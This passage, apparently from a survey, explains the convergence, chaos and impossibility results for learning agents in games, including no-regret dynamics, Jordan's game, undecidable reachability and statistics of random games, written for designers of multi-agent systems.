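Researchers have also designed rules that make the strategies themselves converge, which they call last-iterate convergence. Optimistic multiplicative weights makes a small change to the ordinary rule by having the agent count its latest payoffs twice, as a forecast of the next round. In matching pennies, this turns the outward spiral into an inward one. But Cheung and Piliouras prove that in coordination games, where both agents get the same payoff, the optimistic rule is the chaotic one, rather than the ordinary rule. A designer therefore has to know what sort of game the agents will play before choosing a rule. Convergence can also be arbitrarily slow, according to earlier work that Cai and colleagues review.

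Cai and colleagues' own method turns the old result about averages into one about actual play. Each agent runs an ordinary learner internally but plays the running average of that learner's strategies. The internal learner needs to know what its actions would have earned against the other internal learner, which the agent never meets. Linearity solves this problem. If $\bar u_t$ lists what each action earns against the opponent's running average in round t, the missing payoffs are

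$$u_t = t\,\bar u_t - (t-1)\,\bar u_{t-1}$$

For two agents with two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the upper bound on the duality gap in round t is about 2.8/t, or 0.003 after 1,000 rounds. This bound holds only if both agents use the method. An agent can protect itself by tracking its regret and switching to a standard rule if the regret grows faster than it could with both agents using the method.

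The bound also assumes that agents learn what every action would have earned. Many real agents see only the payoff of the action they took, so they have to keep trying inferior actions to learn about them, and each trial takes them away from equilibrium. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the limits that Fiegel and colleagues proved for this case. The gap for average strategies can shrink like $t^{-1/2}$, but the gap for the strategies themselves can shrink no faster than $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation, or $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability. Reducing the gap tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds for the averages, and at least 1,000 or 10,000 times as many for the strategies themselves.

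Hait and colleagues prove that agents recover the faster rate if they can also see each other's actions, as companies often see their competitors' prices. Their algorithm estimates the game from the data so far, solves a version of it that encourages exploration, and keeps each solution for twice as long as the last, so it seldom changes strategy. The best attainable rate still isn't fully understood even for two-agent zero-sum games, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026).

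### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Matching pennies without exploration produces a regular cycle, but play can become irregular when each agent has one more action. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied two replicator agents playing a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first agent wins a small amount from the second when they tie. They compared this to two broadcasters competing for a time slot. Viewers prefer sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports, and if both companies show the same thing, more viewers choose the company that makes better programmes.

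Sato and colleagues found only regular motion when the payoff for a tie was zero. They then measured how fast small differences between paths grew from five starting points. Three of the five led to chaotic motion when the payoff for a tie was 0.25, and four did when it was 0.5. In the most chaotic case at 0.25, differences grew about tenfold every 47 units of time. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind an arbitrary starting point will lead to.

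The game is still zero-sum, so the results about averages hold, and each agent's long-run average payoff equals its equilibrium payoff. The payoff at any moment varies more, however, and Sato and colleagues point out that a risk-averse agent would prefer the equilibrium. In contrast, *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes agents with strongly aligned interests whose chaotic learning leaves them worse off on average than at equilibrium.

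The theorem of Leonardos and colleagues also covers this game, so any positive exploration rate would remove the chaos. Exploration does not guarantee this outside zero-sum games. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield found that agents with fading memories, which have the same effect as exploration in these equations, can cycle or become chaotic. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer found the same behaviour in two-player games with many randomly drawn payoffs.

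### Sudden jumps with two actions

If each agent has only two actions, exploration guarantees convergence in general-sum games as well. Kianercy and Galstyan prove this by following a small region of starting points. Exploration makes the region shrink steadily, which prevents two probabilities moving in a plane from forming a cycle, so they must settle. The result depends on how the agents explore. Kianercy and Galstyan contrast it with earlier work in which agents usually took their best action and otherwise picked at random. Learning in that work sometimes never settled, even in the prisoner's dilemma.

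Convergence doesn't make the outcome predictable, however, because there can be up to three resting points and a small change in T can remove the one the agents are using. Take a stag hunt in which each agent gets 4 if both hunt stag, nothing if it hunts stag alone, and 3 if it hunts hare. If the other agent hunts stag with probability x, stag earns 4x − 3 more than hare, so the symmetric resting points satisfy

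$$\frac{4x-3}{T} = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

At T = 0.27 there is a stable resting point at which both agents hunt stag more than 90% of the time. As T rises, that rate falls to about 92%, and then the resting point disappears at T ≈ 0.279. The agents move to the only remaining resting point, where they almost never hunt stag. Lowering T again doesn't restore stag hunting, because mutual hare hunting is also stable at low exploration. An engineer who briefly increased exploration to help the agents adapt could permanently end their cooperation.

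Kianercy and Galstyan find that in most coordination games the surviving point is near the equilibrium that is safer for an agent unsure what the other will do. This equilibrium can also be the one with higher payoffs. In their stag hunt, an agent gets 6 if both hunt stag, 3 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and 2 if both hunt hare. More exploration moves the agents from hunting hare to hunting stag.

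A game with only one Nash equilibrium may still have these jumps. If the agents explore at different rates, some of these games have three resting points over a middle range of exploration, two of which correspond to no Nash equilibrium. Such games have only one resting point when both agents explore at the same rate.

### What a third agent removes

Adding an agent can make a simple game chaotic. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte, 2020) shows that ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which is regular for two replicator agents, becomes chaotic when three agents in a triangle each play both of the others. Exploration removes this chaos too, because the convergence theorem extends to zero-sum networks. A more serious problem, noted by Leonardos and colleagues, is that with more than two agents an equilibrium strategy may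 no longer guarantee its user's payoff, and strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together.

A small game shows both problems. Three agents each show heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, it pays 1 to each of them. In one equilibrium, every agent chooses between heads and tails with equal probability, and the average payoff is 0. But if two agents switch to always showing heads, the third loses 2 whenever it shows tails, an average of 1 per round. Its equilibrium strategy protected it against one agent deviating but not against two. An agent can also lose when the others follow a different equilibrium. All heads and all tails are both equilibria, but an agent that shows tails while the others show heads pays 2 every round.

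Learning doesn't solve the third agent's problem if the other two can coordinate. Suppose the other two share a secret coin and both play the side it lands on. The third agent is then the odd one out half the time whatever it does, and loses an average of 1 per round forever. It has no regret, because neither always playing heads nor always playing tails would have done better. All three agents' average strategies are half heads and half tails, so these averages form an equilibrium in which the third agent should break even.

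The derivation from regret to equilibrium does not work in general with three agents, because the average payoff of a fixed action can depend on how the other two agents' choices are correlated. With two agents, it depends only on the opponent's average strategy. The derivation still works in zero-sum networks, where each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from two-agent games, but the resulting equilibrium may not protect any agent against changes in the others' strategies.

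### Poker with two players and with six

Poker programs show this difference in practice. Heads-up poker has two players, and one wins what the other loses. In *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues describe a program that learned by playing against itself with a rule that keeps regret small at every decision. They calculated that even an opponent who knew the program's strategy exactly could win at most about a thousandth of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand on average. They used the program's latest strategy rather than its average and had no proof that the latest one would converge, but their calculation made such a proof unnecessary.

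Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), plays against five opponents. It also learned from self-play and beat elite professionals over 10,000 hands. But no theorem guarantees that self-play reaches an equilibrium in six-player poker, and even an equilibrium strategy wouldn't necessarily have protected it from losses. The evidence for its strength is its record against those professionals, which doesn't limit how much it could lose to opponents who play differently, especially if several of them work together.

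MacQueen and Wright have since proved a partial guarantee in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023). It applies when a game is close to a sum of two-player zero-sum games and any approximate equilibrium of the whole game is close to an equilibrium of each two-player game. A strategy learned by self-play with small regret then nearly secures the value of every two-player game, which limits its possible losses to new opponents, even if they cooperate. They illustrate the result with Leduc poker, which uses a tiny deck. Applying it to six-player hold'em would require showing that the full game meets both conditions closely enough for the limit to be useful.

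## Proofs that no general guarantee exists

The guarantees for two agents relied on special features of the game, usually that one agent's gain is the other's loss. A designer who doesn't know what game the agents will play would want a learning rule that reaches an equilibrium in every game. Four results limit which rules could do this, although each depends on assumptions that some learning rules don't satisfy.

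### Agents that know only their own payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if each agent adjusts its strategy based on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on the other agents' payoffs. The replicator equation and Q-learning are uncoupled. Programs from competing companies will usually have to use uncoupled rules, because companies seldom tell each other what they reward their programs for. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium.

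The theorem covers rules that are smooth differential equations in the current strategies. A rule counts as convergent only if small deviations from the equilibrium die out exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell give an example game and prove that every such rule fails in some game arbitrarily close to it. The failure therefore doesn't depend on an exact coincidence in the payoffs.

Their example, which James Jordan introduced in 1993, is the three-agent ring game described earlier with M = 1, so each agent gets 1 if its choice differs from the next agent's and 0 if they match. At the only equilibrium, every agent shows heads half the time. Now suppose that agent i gets $a_i$ instead of 1 when it shows heads and the next agent shows tails. At equilibrium, agent i must earn the same from heads and tails, so the next agent's probability of heads satisfies

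$$a_i(1-x_{i+1}) = x_{i+1}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x_{i+1} = \frac{a_i}{1+a_i}$$

Each agent's equilibrium strategy thus depends on another agent's payoffs and not on its own. If $a_3$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the first agent has to show heads 52.4% of the time, although its own payoffs have not changed.

Suppose an uncoupled rule converged in all these games. With $a_3 = 1.1$, the first agent would have to stop changing when it showed heads 52.4% of the time and the others showed heads half the time. Its rule can't depend on $a_3$, so it would also have to stop changing at that point in the original game. The same argument works for every value of $a_3$ near 1. So in the original game, when the other two play half and half, the first agent would not move back to half and half after a small deviation. The same is true of the other two agents.

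Near the equilibrium, a three-by-three matrix describes how small deviations change. Each diagonal entry is the effect of one agent's deviation on that agent's own rate of change, and all three can be shown to be zero. The matrix's eigenvalues are the rates at which deviations grow, and they add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero. For the agents to converge, all three eigenvalues would need negative real parts, but then they couldn't add up to zero.

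In Jordan's game, the replicator equation for the first agent is $x_1' = x_1(1-x_1)(1-2x_2)$, and the other two agents follow the same pattern around the ring. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are −1/2 and a pair with real part 1/4. If all three agents deviate by the same amount, they return to equilibrium. Any other small deviation grows into an outward spiral that doubles in size about every 2.8 units of time.

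The theorem does not cover zero-sum games with two agents because, as Hart and Mas-Colell point out, an agent may be able to infer the others' payoffs when the class of games is restricted. In a two-agent zero-sum game, an agent that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. Convergence can still fail in other games with only two agents. In their other example, two agents each choose a point in a disc. When one is near the centre, the other wants to be in the same direction but twice as far out. The only equilibrium has both at the centre, but every uncoupled rule that converges in the neighbouring games makes the centre unstable.

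Exploration can restore convergence if the designer accepts an approximate equilibrium. In Jordan's game, exploration subtracts T from each growth rate, so once T exceeds 1/4 the agents spiral inwards to a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). With $a_3 = 1.1$ and T = 0.3, the three agents then play heads about 52.0%, 48.8% and 50.7% of the time respectively, compared with 52.4%, 50% and 50% at the Nash equilibrium.

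### A loop of equilibria

Letting the agents share their payoffs would not solve the problem in every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves an impossibility result for all learning rules that are continuous, deterministic and dependent only on the current strategies. The result holds even if the agents know everything about the game.

The proof uses a game that Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986. Two agents each have three actions. The rows are the first agent's actions, the columns are the second's, and each cell lists the first agent's payoff and then the second's.

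| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six pairs of actions are equilibria: AA, AC, BC, BB, CB and CA. Each pair differs from the next in only one agent's action, and that agent earns the same from both actions, so every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium. The same is true of the last pair and the first, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

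The loop has a hole through it, but the set of all joint strategies is solid. If learning carried every joint strategy to the loop and kept it there, it would continuously shrink a solid shape onto a ring. This is impossible, just as you can't push every point of a rubber sheet out to its rim without tearing it. Milionis and colleagues make this precise with the Conley index, which records the holes in a set that attracts its surroundings. The loop's index differs from that of the whole space, so the loop can't attract every starting point in the sense the theorem requires.

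That sense is strict. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that every start leads to an equilibrium if both agents head straight for AA. But if the agents also rest at every other equilibrium, tiny errors could move them along the loop from AA to BB and then slightly off it. The rule would then send them back to AA through strategies far from equilibrium, and this could happen repeatedly. The theorem requires that arbitrarily small errors never produce such a cycle away from the equilibria, and no rule for this game can meet that requirement.

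The game is also degenerate, meaning it has exact ties that almost any change in the payoffs would break. For example, when one agent plays B, the other earns the same from all three actions. Milionis and colleagues show that every game without such ties has a rule that meets their strict requirement. Under this rule, the agents move straight towards one chosen equilibrium at a speed proportional to what they could gain by deviating, so they also stop at any other equilibrium they meet on the way.

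Milionis and colleagues extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria, at which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. These form a thick tube around the loop, and the hole remains for ε up to at least 0.09, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Small changes to the payoffs don't close it, so the result applies to a randomly drawn game with positive probability. However, it only rules out learning rules that let agents keep returning to every approximate equilibrium and to nothing else. The straight-line rule doesn't meet this requirement in the games without ties because it leaves some approximate equilibria for an exact one, but it would still suit a designer who only wants the agents to finish near some equilibrium.

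### From the halting problem to the designer's question

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) prove in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* that no general method can determine whether learning will reach a given goal in a given game. This matters even to a designer who doesn't need a rule that works in every game and only wants to check their own.

Their proof starts from the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that follows a finite list of instructions to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every machine and input, whether the machine eventually halts. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that ran the first on the second program's own code and then did the opposite of what the first predicted, so the prediction would be wrong.

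Andrade and colleagues show that the replicator equation in a certain game can simulate every Turing machine. Each machine and input has a corresponding starting strategy, and each possible output has a corresponding set of strategies. Learning that begins at the starting strategy reaches the set if and only if the machine halts with that output. A program can compute both the starting strategy and the set, so constructing them doesn't require already knowing whether the machine halts.

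The construction has four steps:

1. Write the symbols on the tape as the digits of two whole numbers, and the machine's internal state as a third.
2. Find differential equations, built from polynomials, that carry these numbers through the machine's steps. Cardona and colleagues, who were studying the flow of fluids, had already constructed such equations on a sphere in 18 dimensions, with polynomials of degree 58.
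3. Extend the equations to the space around the sphere so that solutions approach it, and shift everything so that all the coordinates stay positive.
4. Give the game one action for each distinct product of variables in the polynomials, plus one more. With suitable payoffs, a change of variables turns the equations into the replicator equation for this game.

The game has two agents with matching payoffs, and both start with the same strategy, so their strategies stay identical. It needs at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ actions, though Andrade and colleagues think this bound is much too high.

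A designer needs to know whether learning will reach a given set of strategies, a question called reachability. The set could be a goal, such as the robots sharing an aisle without collisions, or a set that they must never enter. Suppose a program could answer this question correctly for every game, starting strategy and target set. Anyone could then determine whether a given machine halts by translating it into a game, a start and a target, and running the program on them. Turing's theorem rules this out, so no such program exists.

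A simulation can confirm that learning reaches a target, but it can't confirm that learning never will, because learning might still reach the target after the simulation stops. Similarly, the verifier in a guaranteed safe AI system can't always give an answer and always be correct. It can still prove that many particular systems are safe and decline to approve the rest. The designer can also try to avoid the question by showing that the strategies can't leave a safe set.

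Andrade and colleagues conclude that convergence to equilibrium is also undecidable in general, because it is a special case of reachability. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and the target sets in the construction represent a machine's outputs, not equilibria. Their result about reaching a set still rules out a general method for checking whether a goal will be reached.

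The undecidable game has only two agents, so a designer can't rely on having few agents for safety. Exploring agents in two-agent zero-sum games are guaranteed to converge however many actions they have, so the protection comes from the zero-sum payoffs. Small regret doesn't provide this protection, because the bound on the replicator equation's regret holds in every game. In the undecidable game, an agent that started with all 1.25 × 10¹⁷ actions equally likely would never have a regret above 39.4.

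There are two reasons not to apply the theorem directly to deployed systems. First, an unlimited tape requires probabilities of unlimited precision, but a real computer stores each probability in a fixed number of bits. If its rule is also deterministic, the computer must eventually repeat an earlier state, so a long enough simulation would settle the question in principle, though it could take far longer than anyone can wait. Second, real agents learn in steps, and Andrade and colleagues prove only that multiplicative weights can imitate machines for a limited number of steps, if the step size is small enough. Errors relative to the continuous equation can grow exponentially, and it is an open question whether the stepwise rule can imitate every machine for an unlimited number of steps.

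### When each step is too hard to compute

The straight-line rule reaches an equilibrium from every starting point, but the agents have to know where the equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether a rule can converge in every game if the time needed to compute each step may grow no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. Problems solvable this quickly make up the class P. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium, and most computer scientists believe that it contains problems outside P.

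Biggar and colleagues prove that if every step of the straight-line rule were easy to compute in all games, then P would equal PPAD. The first step gives the direction of a line that contains the equilibrium. They give a fast method for finding any equilibrium on a known line, so the agents could find it without taking the remaining steps.

They also construct a rule for games without ties. It divides the joint strategies into regions, sends the agents towards an equilibrium in their own region, and blends the directions near the boundaries. If the game has a single equilibrium, every direction points straight at it. If it has several, the direction at a randomly chosen point almost certainly points straight at none of them. Computing one step would therefore reveal whether the game has more than one equilibrium. Deciding this is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, which includes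 many scheduling and routing problems. If the steps were easy to compute, a fast randomised algorithm could solve every problem in NP.

Their broadest theorem concerns the usual way to prove convergence, which is to find a quantity that falls at every step until the agents reach equilibrium. The divergence D was such a quantity for exploring agents in zero-sum games. If a learning rule worked in every game, and both its steps and such a quantity were easy to compute, then finding an equilibrium would be a downhill search in which a computer could quickly check that each step lowers the quantity. PPAD would then equal CLS, a class contained within it, and computer scientists think this is unlikely. Designers are therefore unlikely to find an easily computed quantity that proves convergence in every game.

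The remaining possibility is a rule with easy steps but no such certificate. Biggar and colleagues' Impossibility Conjecture is that P equals PPAD if any rule with easy steps converges to equilibrium in every game. The conjecture appears to still be open. The known difficulty of finding equilibria doesn't settle it, because such a rule might take exponentially many steps. A rule that needed 2⁵⁰ steps would run for more than 35,000 years at a thousand steps a second, so a proof that it eventually converged would not help a designer.

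Biggar and colleagues also explain why a proof of the conjecture may be hard to find. They imagine Bob, who tries to find an approximate equilibrium by asking Alice what step her convergent rule takes at points he chooses. Alice answers each time with a tiny step that Bob could have calculated himself, and afterwards she can still describe a convergent rule that gives all those answers. If P and PPAD differ, there is always some game in which Alice can keep Bob from finding an approximate equilibrium this way. A proof therefore probably has to use the rule's internal workings, not just the steps it produces.

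### Agents that forecast their payoffs

Worst-case proofs do not show how typical games behave, though statistics of random games can help to show this. But one of the difficulties is widespread. Milionis and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, for the family of rules that includes the replicator equation, equilibria in which agents randomise do not attract all nearby strategies in effectively all games. Learning can still settle at equilibria where every agent plays a single action, so the problem is most serious in games such as Jordan's that have no equilibria of this kind.

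Giving the agents some memory can help. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, study agents that keep extra internal quantities as well as their strategies. In one version, each agent keeps a smoothed record z of the payoffs p that its actions earn, and learns as if the payoffs were

$$p + \gamma\lambda(p - z), \qquad\text{where}\qquad \dot z = \lambda(p-z)$$

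When λ is large, the extra term estimates how fast the payoffs are changing, so the agent responds to a forecast of its payoffs γ units of time ahead. The agent still uses no information about the other agents' payoffs.

Forecasting can help in Jordan's game. A short calculation for the replicator equation with large λ shows that the outward spiral turns inwards when γ is between 1 and 4. With a shorter forecast the agents react too late, and with a longer one they overreact to each other's changes. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem doesn't cover agents that forecast, because their next move depends on more than the current strategies.

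Toonsi and Shamma prove that this kind of escape is possible in many games. If a finite game has an isolated equilibrium at which every agent plays all its actions, and meets a regularity condition that almost all games satisfy, then some uncoupled rule with extra internal quantities converges to that equilibrium from nearby starts. The rule still works if the payoffs change slightly. The theorem does not cover distant starts. The rule is also chosen to suit the game, so its designer may need to know the agents' payoffs, even though the agents can run it without knowing each other's.

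No single rule of this kind works in every game. Toonsi and Shamma compare two networks of four agents. One is a ring, in which each agent's payoff depends on the next agent's choice, and the other is two separate pairs. Each agent has the same payoff table in both networks, and the same joint strategy is an equilibrium in both. They prove that, under mild conditions, a rule that makes this equilibrium stable in one network can't make it stable in the other.

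The proof again uses the matrix that governs small deviations. Its determinant is the product of its eigenvalues, and if they all have negative real parts, the sign of the determinant depends only on the size of the matrix. So if both networks are stable, their determinants must have the same sign. But rewiring the agents swaps an odd number of columns, which reverses the sign. In Toonsi and Shamma's example, each agent has four actions and plays them equally often at equilibrium. Forecasting agents can converge in the ring, but the same agents can't converge in the pairs. An operator could therefore make a stable fleet unstable by changing which robots share an aisle, without altering any robot's program or payoff table.

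To converge to some equilibria, agents also need internal quantities that are unstable by themselves. An agent with such quantities may fail to settle on its best action even after its payoffs stop changing. The designer would then gain convergence among agents designed to work together but lose sensible behaviour in a fixed environment.

### Random search and its cost

Randomness is another way around the impossibility proofs. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that uncoupled agents can find equilibria by experimenting at random if they have some memory. When a game has an equilibrium in which every agent plays a single action, remembering the last two rounds is enough for play to converge to such an equilibrium with probability 1.

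Under one simple rule, an agent repeats its action if nobody changed actions between the last two rounds and it couldn't have done better by changing its own. Otherwise, it chooses at random. Once the agents have played an equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there, because none of them has a reason to change. If they repeat any other combination, at least one agent could do better and eventually changes its action, which starts the search again.

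The agents have to play the equilibrium by chance in two consecutive rounds. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 possible joint actions, so if only one is an equilibrium, the search takes about a million rounds on average. With twenty agents, it takes about a trillion. During the search, the agents try every kind of joint action, including any that the designer wants to prevent.

### Predicting cycles instead of equilibria

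A designer could also try to predict what learning does, rather than require it to reach equilibrium. Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024), in *Swim till You Sink*, do this for a noisy version of the replicator equation. They draw an arrow from one combination of actions to another if a single agent can make the change without lowering its own payoff. A sink equilibrium is a group of combinations in which agents can get from any one to any other by following arrows, and no arrow leads out of the group. They then estimate how likely learning is to end in each sink equilibrium.

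In Jordan's game, all heads and all tails have arrows leading out, and the other six combinations form a cycle with no exit. The method therefore predicts that the agents will keep moving through those six, and that two of the three will earn 1 at each combination. Although the system never settles, a designer could use this prediction to check whether all six combinations are acceptable.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a fast algorithm can find the region where replicator learning ends up from any given start. Such an algorithm would not contradict the undecidability result, since knowing the region isn't enough to determine which parts of it the strategies will visit.

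Hakim and colleagues' algorithm finds all the sinks in time roughly proportional to the length of the full payoff table. But for thirty agents with two actions each, that table has about 32 billion entries. If each agent's payoffs depend only on its neighbours in a network, the game can be described much more briefly. Finding the sinks from that shorter description is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

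## Statistics of randomly drawn games

An impossibility proof needs only one game where learning fails, so a designer may ask how common such games are. Researchers have studied this by drawing payoffs at random, letting agents learn, and counting how often they settle. Two lines of work have done this for growing numbers of agents, with seemingly opposite results. One found that learning almost never settles once there are many agents, while the other found that agents reach an equilibrium in almost every game that has one in which nobody randomises.

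### Two agents with fifty actions

Galla and Farmer studied two agents with 50 actions each. They drew the two agents' payoffs for each pair of actions from a normal distribution with correlation Γ. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at Γ = 0 the two payoffs are unrelated. They held the game fixed and let the agents learn by the rule behind the Q-learning equation, with α/β corresponding to T. A low T thus means that agents have long memories or respond sharply to small differences in reward.

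The agents settled when the game was close to zero-sum and T was high. When the payoffs were unrelated and T was low, they usually kept moving, sometimes in a cycle but often chaotically. In the most irregular cases, an action was common for a while and then fell to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and no test run while the probability was that low would show the action. Payoffs also alternated between long calm periods and violent swings, so an operator who watched the system for a calm month could easily conclude that it had settled.

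Galla and Farmer also measured the dimension of the chaos, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the motion. If the dimension is low, an observer can forecast the agents' behaviour from past moments that resemble the present, but if it is high, no realistic amount of data contains a close enough match. The dimension was highest at a correlation of about −0.6, for reasons they did not understand. They conjectured that in some games every learning rule would end in chaos of this kind, but they tested only one family of rules.

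In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) tested six learning rules, including the replicator equation and a rule in which each agent tries to anticipate the other's next move. They compared these with a much simpler process in which two agents take turns to play their best response to the other's last action. That process ends either in a pure equilibrium, where every agent plays a single action, or in a loop. The researchers counted the actions that each agent plays in loops, C, and the pure equilibria, n, and used C/(C + n) to predict how often learning would fail to settle. A game with one pure equilibrium and one loop of two actions per agent scores 2/3.

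Across 1,000 random games with 20 actions, the score accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in how often each of the six learning rules failed to converge. Failure to converge is therefore not specific to Q-learning, although convergence under one rule coincided with convergence under another only about 60% of the time. Loops are also common. At least one appears in 84% of games with 30 actions and unrelated payoffs, and in 97.3% of games with 10 actions and a payoff correlation of −0.7.

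### More agents, more instability

Sanders, Galla and Farmer extended the method to p agents in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016). In their games, the correlation between any two agents' payoffs is Γ/(p − 1), where Γ is what they call the competition parameter. Γ therefore runs from −1, where the payoffs add up to zero, to p − 1, where all agents get the same payoff.

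Simulations of this kind soon become impractical because the payoff tables are so large. A game with ten agents and ten actions per agent needs a hundred billion random numbers. Sanders and colleagues therefore simulated two agents with 50 actions each, three with 12, four with 6 and five with 4, using 500 random starts for each combination of Γ and T. They counted a run as settled if no probability varied by more than 1% over 10,000 steps, and stopped any run that had not settled after 500,000 steps.

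With each added agent, learning failed to settle over a wider range of exploration rates T. In zero-sum games, two agents settle at any positive T, as the two-agent convergence theorem requires, but three or more failed to settle over a range of positive T. A few runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly converged to a fixed point, so the cut-off may have misclassified some runs.

For larger games, Sanders and colleagues used a calculation that becomes exact as the number of actions grows. When payoffs are unrelated, it takes only a few lines. Let x be an action's probability divided by its probability under uniform play, so that x averages 1 across an agent's actions. Let the unit of payoff be the standard deviation of the rewards of an agent's actions when everyone else plays uniformly. Suppose that the agents have settled.

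1. Each action's reward is an average over a huge number of random payoffs, so the rewards follow a normal distribution. Their variance is $q^{p-1}$, where q is the average of x². If the other agents favour some of their actions, q is above 1 and the rewards vary more.
2. At a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), ln x equals the reward divided by T, plus a constant. So ln x also follows a normal distribution, with variance $s^2 = q^{p-1}/T^2$.
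3. For a distribution of this shape with an average of 1, the average of x² is $e^{s^2}$, which must equal q.

Combining the last two steps gives

$$T^2 = \frac{e^{(p-1)s^2}}{s^2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at s² = 1/(p − 1), where it equals e(p − 1). The agents can therefore settle in this way only if

$$T \ge \sqrt{e\,(p-1)}$$

Sanders and colleagues show that the resting point is stable above this boundary. Every finite game still has a QRE below the boundary, but assuming that learning comes to rest at a point with these statistics gives no solution there.

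| Agents | Lowest T at which learning settles | How much more often an agent plays an action one standard deviation better than average, at that T |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.7 times |
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.4 times |
| 101 | 16.5 | 1.1 times |

The last column follows from the value of s at the boundary and shows a drawback of convergence. A designer could make 101 agents settle by raising T to 16.5, but the agents would then be predictable mainly because they chose almost at random, hardly distinguishing good actions from average ones.

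For competitive games, with Γ below zero, the boundary has no simple formula, but it approaches the same value as agents are added. This is because the payoffs of many agents can add up to zero without any two agents being strongly opposed. In a zero-sum game, the correlation between two agents' payoffs is −1 with two agents but −0.01 with 101, so the strong opposition that makes two-agent zero-sum games well behaved mostly disappears.

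Chan and colleagues extended the calculation to agents with aligned interests. For many agents whose payoffs have pairwise correlation c, their numerical results suggest a boundary of (1 + c)√(e(p − 1)). By this formula, agents with identical payoffs need about twice as much exploration as agents in a zero-sum game. Below the boundary, learning has several fixed points.

The calculation matched the simulations well for two agents with 50 actions. For five agents with four actions, learning settled at lower exploration rates than predicted, so the formula seems to overstate the instability of small games. Nobody has simulated large random games with both many agents and many actions.

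The effect of adding agents also depends on how the payoffs are scaled. An agent's reward from an action is an average over everything the others might do, so the differences between actions shrink as more agents join. Sanders and colleagues scale the payoffs up to compensate. Without that scaling, if every entry in the payoff table has a standard deviation of 1 and each agent has 50 actions, the boundary is at T = 0.23 for two agents and 0.047 for three, so learning settles with less exploration when there is a third agent. The result that more agents need more exploration therefore applies when the differences in reward between an agent's actions stay the same size as the group grows.

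### Many agents with two actions

Instability doesn't require a long list of actions. Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, analysed a game named after a model of disordered magnets. Each of many agents has two actions and plays a separate random game with every other agent, but has to use the same action against all of them. Let $m_i$ be the probability that agent i plays its first action minus the probability that it plays its second. If neither action has a built-in advantage, the Q-learning equation becomes

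$$\dot m_i = (1-m_i^2)\left(\sum_j A_{ij}m_j - T\ln\frac{1+m_i}{1-m_i}\right)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is what agent i gains by playing its first action instead of its second when agent j plays its first. All agents playing half and half is a resting point. Near it the logarithm is about $2m_i$, so exploration shrinks deviations at rate 2T, while the payoffs amplify them. Let σ² be the sum of the variances of $A_{ij}$ over all of an agent's opponents, and let Γ now be the correlation between $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$. A standard result on large random matrices gives (1 + Γ)σ as the fastest rate of amplification. Half-and-half play is therefore stable only if

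$$T > \frac{(1+\Gamma)\,\sigma}{2}$$

With Γ = −0.5 and σ = 1, the threshold is T = 0.25. Chan and Galla simulated one such game with 100 agents. At T = 0.3, every agent ended up playing its two actions with equal probability, but at T = 0.1 the agents in the same game never settled.

At Γ = −1 the threshold is zero, which agrees with the theorem that exploring agents always converge in zero-sum networks. For any other Γ, the threshold rises with the number of agents if the stakes of each pairwise game stay the same. Quadrupling the number of opponents doubles σ, which doubles the exploration needed.

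The game is more stable when agents have built-in preferences for one action, because they respond less to what the others do, and the threshold falls. Chan and Galla also studied a version in which some agents always take part with a fixed action, while the rest learn whether to take part or sit out. Charging the learners more to take part made the system more stable, because they took part less often. Replacing fixed agents with learners usually made it less stable, but when nearly all the agents were already learners, adding more could restore stability, an effect that tests with only small shares of learners would not reveal.

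### Where best responses lead

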